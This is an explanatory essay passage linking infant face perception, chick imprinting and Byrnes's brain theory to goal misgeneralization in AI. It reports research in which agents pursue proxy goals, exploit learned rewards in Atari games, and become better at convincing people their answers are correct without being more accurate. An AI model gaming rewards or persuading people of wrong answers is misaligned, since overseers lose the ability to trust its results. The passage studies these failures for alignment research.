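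A comparison with brain activity suggests that such models capture something about young infants in particular. In 2025, researchers found that a network trained on infants' head-camera video predicted activity in the visual cortex of two-month-olds better than did CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP made better predictions for adults. The infant-trained network may resemble an infant's brain because it had similar experience, or because it learned less and its cruder features match an immature cortex. Testing a network trained on an equally small set of internet photographs would help separate the two explanations.

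Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter comparison because researchers can record everything a chick has ever seen. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen, and has found that they can recognize it from new angles. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick moving around it would see. They trained transformers on those images to represent successive views similarly, and the transformers also learned to recognize the object from new angles.

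Transformers have few built-in assumptions about images, so this result weakens the claim that a newborn animal needs special machinery to learn so quickly from so little. The reward for continuity is still an inductive bias, and chicks appear to depend on something like it. In a 2018 experiment by Justin and Samantha Wood, chicks needed to see an object move smoothly to recognize it across changes of view. However, both the animals and the networks only had to tell one familiar object from another, so the task doesn't test recognition of a whole category or recognition through fog.

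### From networks back to infants

Even if infant-like visual diets make networks more robust, that wouldn't show that infants benefit from poor eyesight in the same way. Networks also become more robust when they train on hundreds of millions of photographs or on repainted ones, and nobody concludes that infants learn that way. A simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but researchers need evidence from children to show that it works in them.

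The evidence is mixed even for the patients who inspired the hypothesis. The hypothesis fits people who gained sight late in childhood, after their eyes had had years to mature. It fits poorly with infants treated in their first months, who later had the same trouble with the spacing of facial features. In 1999 Daphne Maurer and colleagues measured the eyesight of 28 infants immediately after cataract treatment at ages from one week to nine months, and it was no better than a normal newborn's. So these infants did start with blurred vision, only later than usual. Their difficulties suggest that the timing of experience matters, the explanation the hypothesis was meant to replace.

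The same research group made a similar argument about colour. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten children in India who had gained sight late. The children were much worse at naming what pictures showed when the colour was removed, while normally sighted children did equally well without it. The researchers suggested that newborns' poor colour vision teaches the brain not to depend on colour.

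Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the data. Some of the normally sighted children named almost every picture correctly, so colour had little room to improve their scores. A rise from 94% to 97% halves a child's errors but adds only three points, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds ten points but removes only a fifth of the errors. Wallis and Martin used a statistical model that allows for this, and found that the evidence favoured no difference between the groups by a factor of 3 to 33, depending on the assumptions. Because there were only ten patients, this result casts doubt on the claim that late-sighted people rely more on colour but doesn't disprove it.

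Resemblances between networks and infants can also mislead. Cai and colleagues tested their network on a computer-generated version of the visual cliff, an experiment in which infants hesitate to crawl over a glass floor with a drop beneath it. The network trained in the natural order judged the depth correctly in all three scenes, and the one trained in shuffled order did not. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Cai and colleagues take the result as a sign that depth perception comes from early experience and isn't innate. But their network had no innate depth perception, so its success shows only that depth can be learned from such images.

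Researchers have also used early blur to model impaired development. In 2018 Alessandro Achille and colleagues blurred a network's images at the start of training to imitate sensory deprivation, and found a lasting loss of accuracy. Raj and Gandhi reply that the loss is small and worth accepting for robustness. Both groups may be right about networks, since they measured different things, but we need an independent reason to treat early blur as a model of normal infancy rather than of a cataract.

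If the hypothesis is right, children who have cataract surgery might benefit if their sight sharpened more gradually afterwards, as the National Eye Institute suggests. A trial could test this by giving some children weaker lenses at first and later comparing how well they and other patients judge faces. The trial would carry a risk, because prolonged blur in childhood can cause amblyopia.

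## Can a crude built-in detector point a learning system at the right goal?

The experiments so far measured what infants, animals and networks can recognize, but infants also come to care about what they recognize. They want to be near particular people and cry when those people leave. A network that can identify a thousand faces has no such preference, and nothing in its training would produce one. The crude attraction that turns a newborn's eyes towards a face gives the cortex faces to learn from. It might also mark faces, out of everything the infant learns to recognize, as worth seeking.

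### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has built a theory of the brain around such signals. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes (2026) sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is random early in life and becomes useful only through experience. Regions that learn from scratch form the learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of what it does. It runs reflexes and bodily reactions such as goosebumps, and it sends the learning subsystem the reward and error signals that determine what that subsystem learns.

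Byrnes uses these signals to explain why people and squirrels turn out so differently, although both have a cortex that learns in roughly the same way. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward winning respect. On this theory, the difference in motives comes mostly from the training signal rather than from the architecture or initial wiring of the cortex.

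The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs and triggers running. The mouse's visual cortex may also come to represent expanding blobs, but genes can't connect those neurons to an escape response in advance because experience determines which neurons they are. Byrnes concludes that vision needs two processors, the visual cortex for learning and the superior colliculus for steering. He counts newborns' attention to faces, as Morton and Johnson described it, among the brainstem's built-in mechanisms.

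The monkey experiments complicate this division, because the face signal in an adult monkey's colliculus arrives through V1, which is part of the cortex. If the same is true of newborns, the steering subsystem gets its information about faces through a region that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. The theory could probably accommodate this, because V1 contains an orderly map of the visual field. Genes might therefore be able to specify where to find a signal about an edge, even if they can't specify where to find a concept.

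### Connecting an instinct to a learned idea

A hard-wired circuit can respond to pain or a looming shadow, but how one could respond to a social slight is less clear. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who has worked on theories of how the brain trains itself, gives the example of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, but nothing there represents "scientist" or "admired", which are patterns the cortex learned. Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols come to refer to things in the world. Here the question is how a built-in reaction can come to respond to a learned concept.

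The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't give a learning brain the right goal by wiring an instinct directly to the concept. Turner compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer would have to find the part of the trained network that represents trees, but can't know before training where it will be. Concepts such as death or infidelity also form during a person's life, in places that can't be predicted, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires whenever the person thinks of them. The retina's output cells are in a predictable place, however, and Turner had no objection to genes wiring a detector for cute faces to the retina and connecting it to the release of reward.

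Zador's argument was that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Turner's argument would apply even to an enormous genome, because the concept has no address until the person has learned it. Turner concluded that at least one of these statements must be true:

- The genome does find learned concepts, so the problem is solvable and AI engineers might solve it too.
- The genome finds them in some way that engineers can't copy.
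- The genome can't directly reach most of the interesting concepts and events in human thought.

Turner thinks the genome can't reach them, and puts the chance that it reaches several of them at about 3%. If that is right, even a value such as loving one's family must develop from much simpler built-in signals.

Turner reasoned that the brains of people born blind develop such different functional areas that a circuit reading the concept of a person from its usual location would miss it. For faces, the evidence suggests otherwise, at least at the scale of whole regions. When people blind from birth feel 3D-printed faces, the response appears in about the same part of the fusiform gyrus as in sighted people. But a region that size contains millions of neurons, and genes that specified the region would still not specify which neurons respond to the infant's mother.

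One critic replied that evolution must have solved the problem many times, through what they called proxy matching. The genome specifies a simple detector that roughly matches the intended concept during an early phase of learning. The detector labels examples, a learned circuit trains on those labels, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The detector can be cruder than the circuit it trains, because it only has to distinguish the intended concept from the other things the learner might learn instead at that stage.

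Turner replied that this didn't seem to show that the genome reliably locates learned concepts. A second critic had also suggested that genes rely on rough stand-ins, citing research on animals. Turner answered that imprinting, in which a chick learns to follow its mother, starts from things the senses detect directly, so the genome never had to locate a hidden concept. Turner also asked what simple cue could stand in for "someone is cheating me". A third critic argued that bodily states like hunger and fear had control circuits long before the cortex evolved, and that the cortex learns to predict their signals. On this view, the sight of an armed stranger could become linked to the bodily alarm without any gene locating the idea of an armed stranger.

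The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In proxy matching, genes provide a training signal and a circuit in a known place, and learning makes that circuit respond to the concept, so the genes don't have to search the cortex for it. Byrnes's theory has circuits of this kind, called Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or getting goosebumps. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken.

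*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) applies this to a toddler's fear of strangers, as an exercise and not as an established finding. A built-in detector signals that an adult is close, and the default reaction is fear. The Thought Assessors learn to predict fear at the sight of that adult. If the adult stays and plays, and nothing bad happens, the fear subsides and the Thought Assessors learn to predict safety. The next time this adult arrives, the detector gives the same signal, but the steering subsystem defers to the learned prediction and the child stays calm. The detector therefore never has to distinguish familiar adults from strangers.

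### How good do the labels have to be?

How well such a scheme works depends on how often the detector's labels are correct, and that depends partly on what the infant sees. Take the invented detector from the discussion of the two-process theory, which responds to 80% of faces and 10% of everything else. If a fraction p of the infant's views contain a face, the share of correct labels is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

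The table gives the result for three values of p.

| Views with a face | Faces labelled, per 1,000 views | Other things labelled, per 1,000 views | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 73% |
| 8% | 64 | 92 | 41% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The first two rows are close to what head cameras recorded for the youngest and oldest infants. A fixed detector would therefore give much better labels early in the first year than late, which is a reason to learn from it only early on.

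Wrong labels don't always do harm. If the detector fires at random on one in ten views without a face, a learner with enough examples will find that a view of a face is eight times as likely to get the label, however rare faces are. It can then become more accurate than the detector that trained it. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose one lamp that looks like a face causes 50 false alarms in every 1,000 views, and the learner picks whatever gets the most labels. It will pick faces if they fill 25% of views and get 200 labels, but the lamp if faces fill only 2% and get 16.

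*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) tested a similar scheme on real video, with hands as the concept to learn. Hands are hard for a general learner to discover because they are small and change shape constantly. The built-in cue was a "mover event", in which something moves into a still part of the picture, then leaves, and the spot looks different afterwards. A program can detect this from changes in small squares of the image without recognizing any object. Rolling balls also triggered the detector, but about 65% of the patches it selected in the videos were hands.

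They trained a standard classifier on 2,500 of those patches. It found only 2% of the hands in new videos, but 97% of the things it classified as hands were hands. Its detections were probably more accurate than its labels because hands that grasp objects resemble one another, while the mistaken patches had less in common. The program then improved in rounds by following each detected hand for up to two seconds to collect new poses, and by learning where hands usually are relative to the face, shoulders and arms. After three rounds it did nearly as well as a version trained on manually labelled pictures.

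More general cues failed. Hands made up 0.5% of the patches selected by a measure of visual salience, 0.2% of those selected by a program for finding objects of any kind, and 16.8% of those selected by motion of any kind. When each classifier found 2% of the hands, the one trained on general motion was right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for the one trained on mover events from the same videos. In these experiments, at least, learning worked with labels that were wrong a third of the time but not with labels that were mostly wrong.

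The second half of the model used the hand cue to learn where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the program recorded the face in the picture and the direction from the face to the event. From these pairs it learned to estimate gaze direction in new people, with accuracy close to that of adults judging the same images.

The conditions of these experiments favoured the model. Actors sat or stood facing a fixed camera and moved objects about on a table, and the gaze program used an existing face detector that was presumably much better than a newborn's. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early. The model fits one odd result from the monkeys raised by masked caretakers. Those monkeys saw hands moving objects every day, so the mover-event cue would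 have worked normally, and they came to look at hands more than at faces.

### Geese that follow boots

Filial imprinting is the best-known case of an animal learning whom to care about, and it can go badly wrong. Many young birds follow an adult, usually a parent, soon after hatching. Imprinting is how they learn what that individual looks like, so they can tell it from strangers. According to *Filial Imprinting*, a 2026 review, this benefits animals that can walk from the start because they are safer beside a protective companion than alone. Goslings imprint on something they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In nature that is almost always their mother, but goslings without a mother have imprinted on boots and boxes.

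Byrnes suggests how this might work:

1. During the critical hours, the optic tectum responds to anything that passes a simple test for being mother-like, and sends a training signal.
2. A learned circuit reserved for "mother" adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is looking at gets a high score.
3. After the critical hours the training signal stops permanently, and the circuit keeps the settings it has.
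4. The score becomes part of the reward signal, so the gosling wants to be near the object and makes plans to get there.

Experiments on chicks support the idea that a built-in detector can be very simple. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* (2022) reports that movement and sound are the most effective ways to get a chick to approach an object. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) reports that chicks imprint on plastic cylinders and on images on computer screens, and that 15 minutes of exposure can be enough. Chicks form a stronger attachment to an object they would have approached anyway, so their built-in preferences affect how strongly they learn as well as what they learn about.

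The permanent stop in Byrnes's third step is doubtful. The 2023 review *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* also calls imprinting irreversible, but the 2019 review *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments in which it was reversible. Chicks that had imprinted on a green ball came to prefer a blue one after long exposure to it, and vice versa. In a later experiment, the preference for the first ball returned after the chicks had spent three days alone, so the first attachment seems to have survived. Byrnes says he feels strongly that the sketch is plausible, but hasn't read enough of the imprinting literature to know if it is correct.

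### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A gosling that follows a boot keeps up, steers round obstacles and stays close, but it is following the wrong object. AI researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralization. A trained agent in a situation unlike its training still acts capably, but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other that it is a mere device following a fixed rule:

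p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Each η is a prior over possible rewards in the first line and over possible devices in the second. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation after a little extra training. Otherwise it failed because it lacked the ability.

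In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it was moved to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The reward had always been for reaching the coin, but going right earned just as much in training and was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at reaching it, because those levels were the only ones where the two goals conflicted.

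The closest parallel to imprinting comes from Shah and colleagues. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points, even though it could see its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. It scored worse by following the wrong partner than it would have by getting stuck, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero.

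A learner's own biases affect which goal it picks up. In one of Langosco's mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line were offered a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in small mazes, most of them on one target and then a second, and recorded which object each agent went for in 276 pairings. Simple scores for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairings. The agents had coherent preferences even between objects they had never seen in training.

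Agents were still attracted to features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second target shared none of them. This resembles the case of the chick whose liking for the first ball returned, although the mechanisms could be quite different. When the targets shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model with only a few variables. That is encouraging, but the mazes were 8 by 8 and contained only a few kinds of object.

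*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied one remedy, which is to train an agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. It also checked that low scores came from agents competently pursuing a stand-in goal, such as collecting keys they had no use for, rather than from an inability to play.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model that behaved as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions under the heading A correctly and refused those under B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two headings were identical.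 The training had selected Alice's behavior, including her refusal to answer B questions. Because the researchers had built both characters into the model, the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common.

The comparison with imprinting is imperfect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training, from goal misspecification, in which the goal it receives is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. Within a gosling's lifetime, imprinting on a boot is a case of misspecification, because the training signal itself labelled the boot as mother. Over evolutionary time it looks more like misgeneralization, because the rule "attach to the first conspicuous moving thing" worked for generations in which that thing was a parent but fails in a laboratory.

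A face detector could go wrong by labelling a lamp as a face. It could also label only faces and still leave the infant attached to something that usually accompanies them, such as a voice or a pair of feeding hands. Perfect labels don't remove this ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from correct labels to predict whether computer code is correct. The agent may learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the labeller would call it correct. The two rules agree throughout training and diverge on code designed to fool the labeller. Similarly, an infant's early experience may not separate "people" from "whatever sets off the detector".

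### Reasons for doubt

Much of the neuroscience is conjecture. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, says that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated and testing them might take large brain-mapping projects. The Asterisk essay lists evidence that fits the theory. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send separate signals to different parts of their learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor, so an internal comparison can act as a reward. These findings make specialized training signals plausible, but none shows a circuit in a human brain that learned a social concept from an innate detector.

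Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains inborn modules, and others compare it to a network that evolution has already trained. The face evidence doesn't settle the question. Monkeys raised without seeing faces failed to develop normal face patches, which fits Byrnes's view. But the region that usually becomes selective for faces is in much the same place in every brain, so the starting structure is not arbitrary.

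Today's language models are not built like the brain in Byrnes's model, as Marblestone grants. They get their basic abilities by learning to imitate human text, without a steering subsystem that has its own senses. If large enough language models can do everything that matters, Marblestone writes, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects that a different kind of AI will eventually be built, one that keeps learning from a built-in reward function as animals do. He thinks the methods that make language models follow instructions won't help with that kind of AI.

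The question of imperfect labels still applies to language models, because after learning from text they train on people's ratings and other rewards. A rating can be as crude a guide to a good answer as three blobs are to a face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

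Decoys are a problem for any fixed detector. A newborn may respond more to a bold checkerboard than to a drawn face, but it can't go looking for checkerboards. A more capable learner that earns reward by triggering a detector can search for whatever triggers it best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that played Atari games for a reward that another program had learned to estimate. In one game, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The estimated reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed there and stayed. In another game, the agent paced back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding and collected reward for nearly catching him.

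In proxy matching, retiring the detector once the learned circuit works protects the learner from later decoys, so a grown goose can't be misled by a cue that no longer trains it. But retiring the detector also makes its early mistakes permanent, as with the boot, while a detector that keeps training the learner remains open to decoys. Chicks seem to have a compromise, since long exposure can change their attachment but doesn't erase the first one. Nobody knows what compromise human infants have, or when a newborn's face detector, if it trains anything, stops doing so. The designers of an artificial system would have to choose a compromise, and according to Byrnes, it is an open problem how to design a reward function that makes an AI care about people.
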